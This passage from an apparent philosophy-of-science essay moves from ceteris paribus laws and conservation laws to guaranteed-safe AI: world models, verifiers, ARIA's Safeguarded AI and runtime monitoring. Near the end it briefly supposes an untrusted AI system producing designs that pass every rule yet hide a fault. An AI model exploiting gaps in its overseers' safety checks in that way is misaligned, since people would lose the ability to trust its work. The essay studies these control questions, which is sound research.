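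Women learned from the advice. Those who took full part in the project were 10 to 23 per cent more likely to know each recommended practice, but they often did not act on what they knew. In the project areas, 94 per cent of women said they knew that they should avoid hard work during pregnancy, but only 53 per cent did so. The gap was about as large in the control areas.

Fieldworkers and mothers told the evaluators that the project should have involved husbands and mothers-in-law, who often share in decisions about food and health. The bank's planning document had mentioned husbands and mothers-in-law once each, and mothers 35 times. This evidence for Pemberton and Cartwright's explanation comes from interviews and a review of the design, not from a comparison between families.

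The evaluators also found faults unrelated to who makes decisions. About 70 per cent of the children who qualified for extra food did not receive it, partly because workers had trouble reading the growth charts. Almost a third of the women who received food shared it with someone else. More than a third of the mothers whose children were receiving food had never discussed nutrition with the local worker or attended a meeting about it.

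In 2003 the charity Save the Children accused the bank of applying a "blueprint" from Tamil Nadu with little effort to adapt it to Bangladesh. The bank's evaluators saw good reasons to accept this criticism. The bank's own 1985 study of Bangladesh had blamed malnutrition mainly on poverty, and British officials had later asked for a better understanding of its causes before anyone designed a large project. The staff who ran the project took a more favourable view and rated its outcome satisfactory. The bank had also begun to prepare a national version before it saw the results of the mid-term study.

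Later evidence suggests that advice can help in Bangladesh under other conditions. The Communication Initiative describes a programme that combined cash payments with nutrition training and invited husbands and mothers-in-law to some sessions. Children's height for their age rose by 0.25 standard deviations, which the researchers considered a large effect. Since the programme combined these measures, the result does not show how much the relatives' attendance contributed.

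### When tendencies can be combined

The World Bank evaluators concluded that extra food improved children's nutrition in Bangladesh, especially that of the most malnourished. Food contributed to children's growth in both Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh, but the effect of advice depended on whether the mother was able and willing to act on it. A tendency is useful in a new setting if its contribution does not depend too much on the other factors there, or if economists know how it depends on them.

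Hausman illustrates this with two laws about the demand for a good. Each 1-dollar rise in its price reduces sales by 1,000 units, and each 1-dollar rise in the price of a substitute increases them by 200. If the good's price rises by 5 dollars and the substitute's by 10, the effects add up to −5,000 + 2,000, so sales fall by 3,000 units.

Effects can also combine by multiplication. Suppose that a 10 per cent rise in the good's own price cuts sales by 10 per cent, and a 15 per cent rise in the price of the substitute raises sales by 3 per cent. Sales become 0.90 × 1.03 = 0.927 of their old level, a fall of 7.3 per cent, whereas adding the effects would give a fall of 7 per cent. Hausman counts both the additive and the multiplicative case as what Mill called mechanical phenomena, because the joint effect is a mathematical function of the separate ones.

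The rule for combining the effects is a separate claim, like Hüttemann's laws of composition. Mill simply asserted that economic causes combine in this way. Hausman thinks only success in predicting combined effects could justify the assertion. A retailer could test the rule by raising only the first price in some shops, only the second in others, and both in a third group. If sales in the third group fall by 1,500 instead of 3,000, the effects do not add, and the retailer needs another rule or more tests.

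Even a known rule is not enough if economists have left out a large cause. Mill criticized his father, James Mill, for this kind of omission. James Mill had defended representative government by arguing that rulers share the interests of the people they rule only under that system. His son thought it a mistake to build a theory on one motive and make only small allowances for everything else.

Someone who knows only one tendency can still make a comparison. If a government taxes coffee, sales may rise anyway because incomes are growing. The law of demand implies only that sales will be lower than they would have been without the tax. The government can estimate the difference by comparing sales with those in a similar region that has no tax, as the evaluators in Bangladesh did with their control areas. To forecast how much revenue the tax will raise, it also needs to know what will happen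 to incomes, tastes and the price of tea.

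## Conservation laws and symmetries as candidates for laws without exceptions

Conservation laws are the usual candidates for laws without exceptions, if there are any. Under a conservation law, the total amount of some quantity in an isolated system never changes. The law of demand can fail when incomes or tastes change, but physicists do not expect any change of circumstances to create energy from nothing. Physicists connect conservation laws with symmetries. A law has a symmetry if it stays the same under some change, such as moving everything a metre to the left or waiting a day. Coulomb's law has both of these symmetries because the force depends only on the charges and the distance between them. *Symmetries as Humean Metalaws* (2022) traces the claim that laws hold universally to the expectation that they have symmetries of this kind.

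### Why energy stays constant

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, in theories of a certain mathematical form, every continuous symmetry gives rise to a quantity that stays constant. The simplest case concerns time. Take a body that moves along a line with position q and velocity v. Physicists describe it with a function L, the Lagrangian, which is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. L may depend on q, v and the time t. The body then obeys the Euler–Lagrange equation,

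d/dt(∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂q.

If L = ½mv² − V(q), this is just Newton's second law, with −∂V/∂q as the force. The energy is

E = v ∂L/∂v − L,

which for the same L equals ½mv² + V, the kinetic plus the potential energy. Writing a for the acceleration, the rate at which E changes is

dE/dt = a ∂L/∂v + v d/dt(∂L/∂v) − (v ∂L/∂q + a ∂L/∂v + ∂L/∂t).

The two terms in a cancel, and the Euler–Lagrange equation makes the two terms in v cancel as well. That leaves

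dE/dt = −∂L/∂t.

So E is constant if L does not depend explicitly on time, that is, if L changes only when the body's position or velocity changes.

Suppose an electric trap pulls a charged particle towards its centre as a spring would, so that the Lagrangian is L = ½mv² − ½kq², and an experimenter sets k with a voltage. While the voltage is constant, so is the particle's energy. If she raises k, the energy grows at the rate ½q² dk/dt. If she doubles k before the particle has time to move, a potential energy of 3 electronvolts becomes 6, and the power supply provides the difference. The outside influence enters the energy equation through the term ∂L/∂t. To remove that term, a physicist has to include the power supply in the system.

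The theorem also assumes that every force comes from a potential energy. Lange (2007), in *Laws and meta-laws of nature*, points out that friction breaks this condition. The equations for a body moving through a thick liquid are the same today and tomorrow, but the body slows down and loses energy. If a force F comes from no potential energy, the equation becomes

dE/dt = Fv − ∂L/∂t,

and for friction Fv is negative. The lost energy heats the liquid. Physicists commonly presume that the fundamental forces, including those between the liquid's molecules, do come from potentials, so that the total energy of the body and the liquid stays constant.

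### Counting every flow

For a system that exchanges energy with its surroundings, the conservation law becomes a balance:

change in stored energy = energy that flows in − energy that flows out.

If the law of conservation of energy is true, it has no exceptions, but anyone who uses it has to count every flow of energy across the system's boundary, including work, heat, light and matter, and every store of energy inside it. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that radium gives off enough heat in an hour to melt more than its own weight of ice, with no visible change in the metal. The energy came from a store inside the atoms that nobody had known about.

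Beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron, was a harder case. Every decay of the same kind should release the same energy, but the electrons' energies ranged from almost zero to a definite maximum. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster measured the heat from such decays in a closed vessel and found only about a third of the maximum energy per decay. Niels Bohr was prepared to give up energy conservation for individual decays. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carried away the missing energy, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos from a nuclear reactor in 1956.

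Anyone can save a conservation law from an apparent violation by positing an undetected flow. Pauli's neutrino was a better explanation than that for the energy missing from beta decay, because it also accounted for missing momentum and angular momentum and eventually set off reactions in a detector. For 26 years, though, physicists relied on energy conservation without being able to detect the particle that was supposed to carry the missing energy.

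### Requirements on forces, or by-products of them

Most physicists trusted energy conservation in decays whose forces they did not understand, and a distinction in Lange (2012), *There sweep great general principles which all the laws seem to follow*, may help explain why. The law might hold by coincidence, because gravity conserves energy owing to the law of gravitation, electricity does so owing to Coulomb's law, and so on for each force separately. Or it might be a constraint, which limits the kinds of force there could be. Lange compares two judges who each hand down a sentence of more than five years for the same offence. They may have decided independently, or a law on minimum sentences may have required it.

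His test is whether energy would still have been conserved if an additional kind of force had acted on the same bodies. If the conservation law is a constraint, energy would still have been conserved, whereas if the law is a coincidence, the outcome would have depended on the new force.

Whether energy conservation is a constraint or a coincidence affects how it can be used in explanations. Suppose a loop of rope is laid over a block so that part of it hangs below. The loop doesn't start to turn round the block by itself. If energy conservation is a constraint, this is because turning would give the rope kinetic energy without lowering its potential energy, since one piece rises for every piece that sinks. The same reason explains why water in a still tank does not begin to circulate. If energy conservation is a coincidence, the explanation has to go through each force on the rope and then,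 separately, each force on the water.

If the known forces conserve energy merely by coincidence, their doing so gives us no reason to expect a newly discovered force to conserve it too. Lange takes physicists' early confidence that radioactivity conserves energy as a sign that they did not think of energy conservation as a coincidence.

A conservation law that is only a by-product of the force laws needs what Lange calls a closure law, which states that no forces exist besides those the force laws cover. The closure law is close to a ceteris paribus hedge. A conservation law that constrains the force laws would not need one, so whether energy conservation holds for undiscovered forces depends on which kind of law it is.

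Many physicists think that symmetries explain why conservation laws are constraints. The equation dE/dt = −∂L/∂t does not show this, because it can also be used to derive the symmetry from the conservation law. If the energy E stays constant in every possible motion, the Lagrangian L cannot depend explicitly on time. Harvey Brown and Peter Holland concluded in 2004 that neither the symmetry nor the conservation law explains the other. Lange answers that a symmetry can explain a conservation law if it is a meta-law, a law that other laws have to obey. He leaves it to science to find out whether there are any meta-laws.

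Philosophers have questioned whether symmetry principles are meta-laws and whether conservation laws are constraints. *Are Symmetry Principles Meta-Laws* defends Lange's account against a supposed case in which angular momentum stays constant without the matching symmetry, but still finds the account open to challenge. *Are All Laws of Nature Created Equal?* argues that the support for meta-laws from physics is "more questionable than usually presented". In *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, Andersen (2017) argues that the same conservation law can serve as a constraint in one context and as a coincidence in another, without really being either. If she is right, calling the law a constraint does not settle how widely it holds.

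### How far the evidence for energy conservation goes

Cartwright's doubts about extending laws beyond the situations physicists can model also apply to conservation laws. Noether's derivation of these laws starts from a Lagrangian, and nobody can write one down for a banknote blowing in the wind.

But some of the evidence that energy is conserved comes from systems for which physicists could not write a Lagrangian. Around 1900, Wilbur Atwater and Francis Benedict shut volunteers in a sealed chamber in Connecticut for days at a time. They measured the energy in the men's food and the heat and work the men produced, including work on an exercise bicycle. Over the whole series, the totals agreed to well within 1 per cent. The chamber was shielded, so Cartwright could call it a nomological machine, but the shielding controlled only what crossed the walls. Energy conservation is therefore much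 better supported outside physicists' models than F = ma is for the banknote.

Cartwright can accept that conservation laws hold without exception. In *The Truth Doesn't Explain Much* she compared natural objects to people in a society, whose behaviour "a handful of general principles" constrain without determining it in detail. Conservation laws constrain objects in this way. When two billiard balls collide on a table, their velocities afterwards have four components, but the conservation of energy and momentum provides only three equations, even if no energy turns into heat or spin. The directions in which the balls leave therefore remain open. Classical mechanics has ten such conserved quantities for any isolated system, far too few to determine the motion of the roughly 10²³ atoms in a banknote. A world could therefore obey all ten conservation laws exactly without having any law that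 determines where the note lands.

### Parity

Lange lists parity, which corresponds to mirror symmetry, among the conserved quantities that physicists have proposed. If the laws have this symmetry, the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. Gravity, electromagnetism and the strong force that holds nuclei together all appeared to have it, and until the mid-1950s physicists generally assumed that every force did.

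In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang were trying to explain why two particles with the same mass and lifetime decayed into states of opposite parity. One possible explanation was that the two were the same particle and its decay violated mirror symmetry. Lee and Yang reviewed the evidence and found that no experiment had tested this symmetry for the weak force, which causes such decays and beta decay.

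Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington tested the symmetry that winter. They cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, used a magnetic field to make its nuclei spin in the same direction around the same axis, and counted the electrons that left along that axis. A mirror parallel to the axis reverses the spin but not an electron's direction of travel along the axis. If the symmetry held, equal numbers would have left in each direction, but many more left in one than in the other. The difference vanished as the cobalt warmed and the nuclei lost their alignment. In January 1957 Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich found the same kind of violation in the decay of muons.

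Physicists then proposed that mirror symmetry holds if one also replaces matter with antimatter. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found that about one in 500 decays of a particle called the long-lived neutral kaon breaks this combined symmetry too.

Parity conservation had looked like a constraint on all forces, but it was a coincidence among the forces physicists had tested, and the weak force violates it. Cartwright would warn against this kind of inference from some forces to another. Energy conservation has stronger support because physicists have tested it for the weak force as well, though an untested force could still violate it.

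A symmetry may also emerge only at low energies. *Gravitons and Pions* (2019) gives the example of phonons, the smallest units of sound in a crystal. They behave like massless particles and have a symmetry like that of special relativity, which the crystal itself lacks.

### Total energy in general relativity

Noether's theorem makes energy conservation depend on a symmetry in time, which space-time can lack in general relativity. An expanding universe lacks it because it changes from one moment to the next. The cosmic microwave background was released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and its wavelength has since stretched by a factor of about 1,100, so each photon has about 1/1,100 of its original energy. The number of photons has hardly changed, and no known store has gained the energy they lost. Some physicists assign the difference to the gravitational field, but general relativity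 has no generally accepted definition of that field's energy at each point.

Two narrower conservation laws still hold in general relativity. Within a small enough region and a short enough time, energy and momentum balance as they do without gravity. An isolated system also has a well-defined total energy and momentum if space-time far away from it is nearly flat. In 2015, for example, detectors in the United States recorded gravitational waves from the merger of two black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses. The merger left a black hole of about 62 solar masses, and the waves carried off the other three as energy.

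The law that total energy stays constant needs a condition, but a definite one that physicists can state in the terms of the theory. Earman and colleagues would call it lazy to replace that condition with a "ceteris paribus" clause. The condition makes no practical difference in engineering, since even light travelling between galaxies loses less than one part in a hundred trillion of its energy in an hour.

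### Whether an unknown force could disturb everyday things

The balance for an everyday object could still fail if some unknown particle or force acted on it. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), Sean Carroll argues that no unknown particle or force can do so noticeably. "Supervenes" means that the everyday world could not be different unless the underlying fields were different too. The theory combines general relativity for weak gravity with the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and the other forces. The physicist Frank Wilczek named it the Core Theory, and in *Physics in 100 Years* (2015) he wrote that experiments have tested it far beyond what chemistry, biology or engineering requires.

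In condensed form, Carroll's argument is:

1. Everyday matter obeys quantum field theory, so anything that influences it must do so through a field that interacts with the known particles.
2. A theory of this kind comes with a limit on energy, below which undiscovered heavy particles make little difference.
3. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle, and everyday processes stay below about 10⁹.
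4. Lighter particles that interacted strongly enough to matter would already have turned up in experiments.
5. Therefore the Core Theory already includes every particle and force that matters in everyday life.

The everyday regime covers a wide range of energies. It includes breaking a chemical bond, which takes a few electronvolts, and splitting a uranium nucleus, which releases about 2 × 10⁸ electronvolts. It excludes black holes, the early universe and the collisions in the largest accelerators. Dark matter can exist as long as it hardly affects ordinary matter.

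The second premise rests on a calculation showing that the influence of a heavy particle typically shrinks as (E/Λ)², where E is the energy of the process and Λ is the energy at which the particle would appear. If E is 10⁹ electronvolts and Λ is 10¹¹ electronvolts, this factor is one part in 10,000. For a chemical process at 10 electronvolts, it is one part in 10²⁰.

Physicists can still detect a tiny influence if nothing else produces the same effect. The weak force is very feeble at everyday energies because the particles that transmit it are so heavy, but it is noticeable because no other known force turns neutrons into protons. A much heavier unknown particle might similarly make protons decay. Physicists have watched large tanks of water for such decays, and their limits for the likeliest kinds imply that a human body would lose less than one proton this way in 100,000 years.

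The fourth premise relies on crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and its antiparticle can annihilate to produce a pair of the unknown particles, at a rate that theorists can calculate from the strength of the interaction. Colliders should therefore have made them. Physicists can detect even invisible products indirectly. At CERN's LEP collider, they measured how quickly the Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak force, decays. Each kind of light neutrino adds about 7 per cent to the rate, and the measured rate matched three kinds, with an uncertainty of less than 0.01 in the number of kinds.

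Colliders could miss a very weak force whose effects add up over many atoms, as gravity's do. Physicists look for such forces by hanging weights on a fine fibre and measuring how much nearby masses twist it. A new force as strong as gravity would have appeared in these experiments unless its range were below about a twentieth of a millimetre.

Carroll's argument improves on Hoefer's appeal to simplicity because it replaces a general presumption with particular searches that could have found something. Cartwright could best reply by questioning the first premise. Since the searches cover only a few particles at a time, she could suggest that some influences arise only in complicated arrangements. In quantum field theory, however, an electron responds to the fields where it is, whether it is in a wire or in a brain. To claim that a living body or a gust of wind contains a further cause, one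 would have to give up that principle rather than just add another force. Cartwright has offered no evidence for such a cause, and in her *Reply* to commentators on *The Dappled World* she admitted that she occasionally overstated the case for a patchwork because the idea delighted her.

Carroll does not claim that the Core Theory makes other sciences unnecessary. Knowing the laws that govern every particle in a glass of water is not enough to predict when the water will freeze. Writing down the quantum state of 300 two-state particles generally takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and check them against experiments on water and other liquids. Even if the same laws held everywhere, scientists would still need a patchwork of methods. *Fundamental Laws and the Completeness of Physics* adds that even a complete physics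 would not, on its own, settle how everything else relates to it.

### A limit of 36 kilojoules

Conservation laws can still give useful limits on systems that nobody can predict. Suppose a device draws at most 10 watts. In an hour it receives at most

10 W × 3,600 s = 36,000 J,

or 36 kilojoules, enough to lift a 100 kg load about 37 metres. If it starts with an energy E₀ in a battery, the work it can do from its own supply is at most E₀ + 36 kJ. The limit holds whatever the device contains and however cleverly someone has programmed it, which is why such limits attract people who want to prove that AI systems are safe.

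However, the limit covers only energy from the device's own supply. A heat pump that draws 10 watts uses 36 kilojoules in an hour, but it can deliver 108 kilojoules of heat to a room because it brings in the other 72 from the air outside. A device can also use a tenth of a joule to close a relay that starts a one-megawatt motor, which then draws 3.6 billion joules from the grid in an hour, 100,000 times the device's own limit. Total energy is conserved in both cases.

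An engineer could also draw the boundary around the grid, and energy would still balance, but the limit would then be whatever the grid can deliver. Energy conservation does not identify the stores of energy within the device's reach, such as fuel tanks, raised weights and charged batteries. To turn 36 kilojoules into a limit on the damage the device can do, she would have to find every such store and show that the device cannot release the energy in any of them.

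## Safety guarantees proved from physical and causal models

The 36-kilojoule limit is a small example of a safety guarantee proved from a model of the world. Such guarantees have the general form

in every situation that the world model M allows, if the environment assumptions A hold, the system satisfies the specification G.

A safety proof of this kind shows that a system will meet its specification if the world model and the environment assumptions are true. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The environment assumptions are conditions on those surroundings that the proof takes for granted, and the specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A computer can check every step of the proof, so this conditional can be as secure as any theorem in mathematics. Only observation can show whether the model and the assumptions are true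 of a particular road or hospital.

### A car on asphalt and on ice

Suppose a driverless car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and its makers want to prove that it can stop within 30 metres. On a level road, friction can slow a car by at most μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the tyres and the road and g is 9.81 m/s². From speed v, the car therefore needs a distance of

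d = v²/2μg.

If the friction coefficient μ is 0.7, a reasonable figure for dry asphalt, the stopping distance d is about 29 metres. The makers can prove that the car stops within 30 metres whenever μ is at least 0.7 and the brakes use all the available grip. On ice, where μ is about 0.1, the car needs about 204 metres, so it would not stop in time for a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. This does not refute the theorem, which covers only roads with μ of at least 0.7.

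Friction is on the list, so the makers know to measure it. Other conditions are harder to notice because they are part of the formula. The formula comes from setting the car's mass times its deceleration equal to μmg, which is correct only if the road is level, the tyres carry the car's full weight and nothing else pushes the car along. Even with μ still at 0.7, the car needs about 34 metres on a downhill slope of 10 per cent. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to brake. An unbraked trailer as heavy as the car doubles the stopping distance to 58 metres. The unlisted conditions are therefore part of the world model, and together they amount to Hempel's proviso that no relevant factors are present beyond those considered.

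In a causal model, the assumption that nothing else interferes takes the form of missing arrows. Suppose hospital software chooses doses of a blood thinner using a model of how dose, age and kidney function affect the risk of bleeding. Its makers might prove that no recommended dose raises the risk above, say, 2 per cent a year. If doctors then start to prescribe a new antibiotic that slows the breakdown of the blood thinner, the true risk may be, say, 6 per cent. In Woodward's terms, the relation between dose and bleeding is invariant under a range of interventions that excludes giving this antibiotic.

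Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, call the difference between a model and the real environment the model gap. They argue that nobody can generally certify that the gap is closed in an open, changing world. They relate the gap to what John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called the qualification problem. This problem is AI's version of the indefinite hedge in ceteris paribus laws. Crossing a river in a rowing boat, for example, requires unbroken oars that fit the boat, a hull that does not leak, and so on, with no obvious end to the list.

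### The founding proposals

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, argued that proof is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems that surpass people. However intelligent such a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible, and checking a proof takes little compute. In their scheme, software carries a proof that it meets its specification, and secure hardware runs only software with such a proof. They described terrorists who try to use AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. The terrorists would fail at each stage because the design program, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would not work without a proof of safety.

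Tegmark and Omohundro also claimed that the behaviour of "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Much of their argument depends on this claim. A proof that something is impossible in a model shows that it is impossible in the world only if the model fits the world. The theorem about the car rules out a stopping distance of 204 metres at that speed, but on ice the car does take 204 metres to stop.

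Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the approach its name and a more cautious definition. Under this definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model must cover every potential effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, "if feasible", over-approximate these effects.

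A model over-approximates the world if the outcomes it allows include every outcome that can happen. For a winter road, a model that lets the friction coefficient μ take any value from 0.1 to 1 over-approximates the friction, while a model that fixes μ at 0.7 does not. If the car is safe in every case the wider model allows, it is also safe in the real case, even if nobody knows which one that is. Requiring over-approximation is therefore right, but requiring it only "if feasible" exempts the cases that matter most. Nobody can tell whether a model includes every possible effect without already knowing what those effects are.

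Dalrymple and colleagues ranked world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
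| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

One system can combine models of different strengths, with a strong model of its own sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggested specifying a set of actions each person might take and proving that the system is safe for all of them.

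### Cheaper proofs and expensive models

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro counted writing proofs among the hard steps and hoped AI would take it over. This has largely happened. According to *Algebraic World Model* (2026), AI systems now write olympiad-level proofs in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs, and have solved some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open.

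In those cases, people supply the mathematics, whereas the system in *Algebraic World Model* first has to work out the rules of a game and then proves which positions a player can or cannot reach. Whether its model matches the game is, in the paper's words, "an empirical question". To answer it, the researchers compared every move that the game engines allowed from a fixed opening, within the player's budget, with the premises of the proofs. Five of the six impossibility proofs held for the original games. The researchers could check every move because a game engine is a program with definite rules, but nobody can check everything that might happen on a road.

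Checking a sample of cases takes less work than a proof but can mislead. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) examines game models that an AI system writes as code and that people accept once the models perfectly predict random play. A program that plans with such a model may concentrate on positions that random play almost never reaches. If random play reaches a certain position once in a million games, a test of 1,000 random games has about a 99.9 per cent chance of missing an error there.

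In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems that write programs for robots, laboratories and factories. They concluded that writing such programs is becoming easy, while trustworthy evidence about what the programs do in the physical world remains hard to obtain. Even judging whether a robot's action succeeded is difficult. In one benchmark, the best of 13 automatic detectors of failed robot actions reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5.

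Formalised physics moves the difficulty in the same direction. Chemists have, for example, written Irving Langmuir's theory of how gases stick to surfaces in Lean. The fraction of a surface that the gas covers at pressure P is

θ = KP/(1 + KP),

where K is a constant for the gas, the surface and the temperature. The derivation needs the premises that every site on the surface is alike, that each holds at most one molecule, and that molecules on neighbouring sites do not affect each other. Lean forces its user to write down every premise the derivation needs, which is a real gain over a textbook. It cannot show that the sites on a particular catalyst are alike.

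The best-known research programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, has also changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched it under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 framework. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could have real economic impact in business and in safety-critical work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA announced that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems and instead build a broader set of mathematical tools, because general AI had improved so quickly. It cancelled its planned work on a general-purpose safeguarded workflow, and now plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity first, probably along with microelectronics. Although ARIA does not give this as its reason, an accurate model is easier to obtain in these fields than on a road, because people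 design most of a computer's or a chip's surroundings and write down how they should behave.

### What known physics contributes

Dalrymple and colleagues based their hope for Level 4 on Carroll's argument that physicists already know the laws governing everyday matter. Omohundro (2024), in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, reported a lot of misunderstanding about how fundamental physics and experimental data combine in engineering models. He agrees that these laws are known and adds that each branch of engineering has its own precise models based on them.

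Defenders of this position say that physicists know what they leave out at each step from particles to materials, and why. When physicists calculate the freezing point of water, they ignore the gravity between molecules because it is too weak to matter. They can also understand a method's errors well. Density functional theory, a standard method for calculating the properties of materials, gives silicon a band gap (the energy needed to free an electron to carry current) of about half the measured 1.1 electronvolts. Physicists knew for decades that the method's answers were too low and did not adjust it to hide this, which is some evidence that they were really deriving results from the theory.

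Sceptics accept much of this but reply that the approximations are local. Engineers simplify differently for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and no general method leads from the lower level to the higher ones. Engineers often measure a quantity instead of deriving it, then add large safety margins to cover the effects they cannot model.

The two sides are largely answering different questions, one about which laws hold and the other about what anyone can calculate from them. The second question matters more for a guarantee. The car's makers measure the friction of asphalt because nobody can derive the figure of 0.7 from the Standard Model, so the proof depends on the accuracy of that measurement. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly concede in a footnote that even a perfect physical theory does not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because the answer depends on facts about human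 cells that physics alone does not supply.

Neither side argues from Cartwright's work, so any comparison with her is an inference, but the resemblance is close. The defenders' position is like Hoefer's, and the sceptics' local models are like Cartwright's patchwork. A system proved safe in a controlled setting resembles a nomological machine, with the world model as its blueprint. Lipton doubts that practical advice depends on which view is right, and that doubt applies here too, because a fundamentalist who cannot carry out the derivation also has to rely on local models.

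Engineering rules may also depend on an unlisted condition, that the designer acts in good faith. Rules for building bridges work well for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to fall could search for a faulty design that satisfies every rule. A proof that the design follows the rules would not reveal the fault. The designer's good faith therefore becomes important if an untrusted AI system produces the designs.

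### What the guarantee is worth

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a proof relative to a world model leaves the problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. He thought proving DNA sequences safe for people would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

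The mathematician Jobst Heitzig argued more generally, in his reply to Omohundro, that one can prove things only about a formal model and that every model is wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what the "guarantee" guarantees.

Strictly, it guarantees the conditional. If the proof is sound and the car fails to stop in time, then an environment assumption was false or the model was wrong. This tells investigators where to look, but a passenger wants to know how likely such a failure is. Dalrymple and colleagues answer with a simple bound. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a system proved safe over those steps is really safe with a probability of at least

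(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose the car's software takes ten steps a second for eight hours, or 288,000 steps. If ε is one in a million, the bound is only about 75 per cent. For a bound of 99.9 per cent, ε has to be about 3.5 in a billion. The proof does not show that ε is this small. To show it by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, the makers would need about 3,000 such days in which the model was never wrong.

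Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem has moved, but the move may be an improvement. Many manufacturers can use one model of tyres and roads, and outside experts can criticise it. A new version of the driving software does not make the old evidence about friction worthless, whereas testing a whole car produces evidence about that car with that software. These advantages are large for tyres but small for human physiology, where no adequate model exists.

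Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the objection applies to every safety strategy. Test results also depend on assumptions about the world. If a driverless car covers a million miles without an accident, and other drivers then start to drive more aggressively around such cars, the record is no longer a good guide to the car's safety. A world model at least makes its assumptions about the environment explicit, but as the unbraked trailer shows, it can leave other important assumptions implicit.

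Another argument is that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. This is weaker because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. An AI system might also have an accurate model that no person could understand or check.

### Proving safety for the worst case

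Heitzig suggested using something like the worst case, since he doubted that probabilities suit human behaviour or unique events. Dalrymple and colleagues' sets of possible behaviours work this way. The car in the example takes 2.9 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second. If a pedestrian in the model can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, he could by then be anywhere within 8.7 metres of where he started. Without predicting what he will do, the proof has to show that wherever he goes in that circle, the car does not hit him.

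A guarantee that covers more possibilities requires more cautious driving. If friction can be as low as 0.1, the car is guaranteed to stop within 29 metres only if it drives at no more than 7.6 metres per second, or 27 km/h. A cyclist moving at 8 metres per second can leave the pedestrian's circle, so covering cyclists requires a larger set of possible positions. As the set grows, the car must drive more slowly, and eventually it can be proved safe only when parked. Worst-case reasoning removes the need to know which of the listed possibilities will occur, but someone still has to decide which ones to list.

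### Checking the model while the system runs

Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to monitor the relevant parts of a world model during use. A car could measure the road temperature and slow down near freezing, but that checks only a condition somebody thought of. The best available protection against unlisted conditions is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. If the model predicts that a certain brake pressure will slow the car by 3 metres per second squared and it slows by only 1.5, something is wrong, whether the cause is ice, a trailer or a fault nobody has imagined.

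Monitoring a road's grip also has limits. A car on ice can brake at up to about 1 metre per second squared, so a gentle test at half that rate succeeds on both ice and asphalt. To confirm directly that μ is at least 0.7, the car would have to make a nearly full emergency stop. Engineers can estimate grip from small amounts of tyre slip, but this relies on another model. The road may also change just after the test, and a warning helps only if a safe alternative remains. An aeroplane in flight, unlike a car, cannot respond to a warning by stopping.

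*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes building this comparison into learning. A delivery robot would keep estimating how well its model fits the warehouse. It would change its behaviour only if this were an improvement under every model consistent with its data, and it would collect more data when its safety margin shrank. If it found a promising shortcut through an area it had rarely visited, the verifier would mark the route as uncertified, since forklifts might use it. This is a research agenda, not a working system, and Delgrange notes that existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and do not scale to general settings.

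Conditions can also change after a system has passed every check. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly on a graphics processor until a driver update reduces the available memory. They recommend recording important assumptions with version numbers, as programmers do with code, and revising the model when evidence from use contradicts it.

### Designs that need few assumptions

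Another approach is to prove a weaker property that requires fewer assumptions about the world. A DNA synthesis machine would need a model of human biology to prove that each sequence is harmless. It needs almost no such model to ensure that it makes only sequences with a valid digital signature, and Tegmark and Omohundro included signature checks among their methods. But the guarantee then covers only the signatures, so safety depends on the people who sign the sequences.

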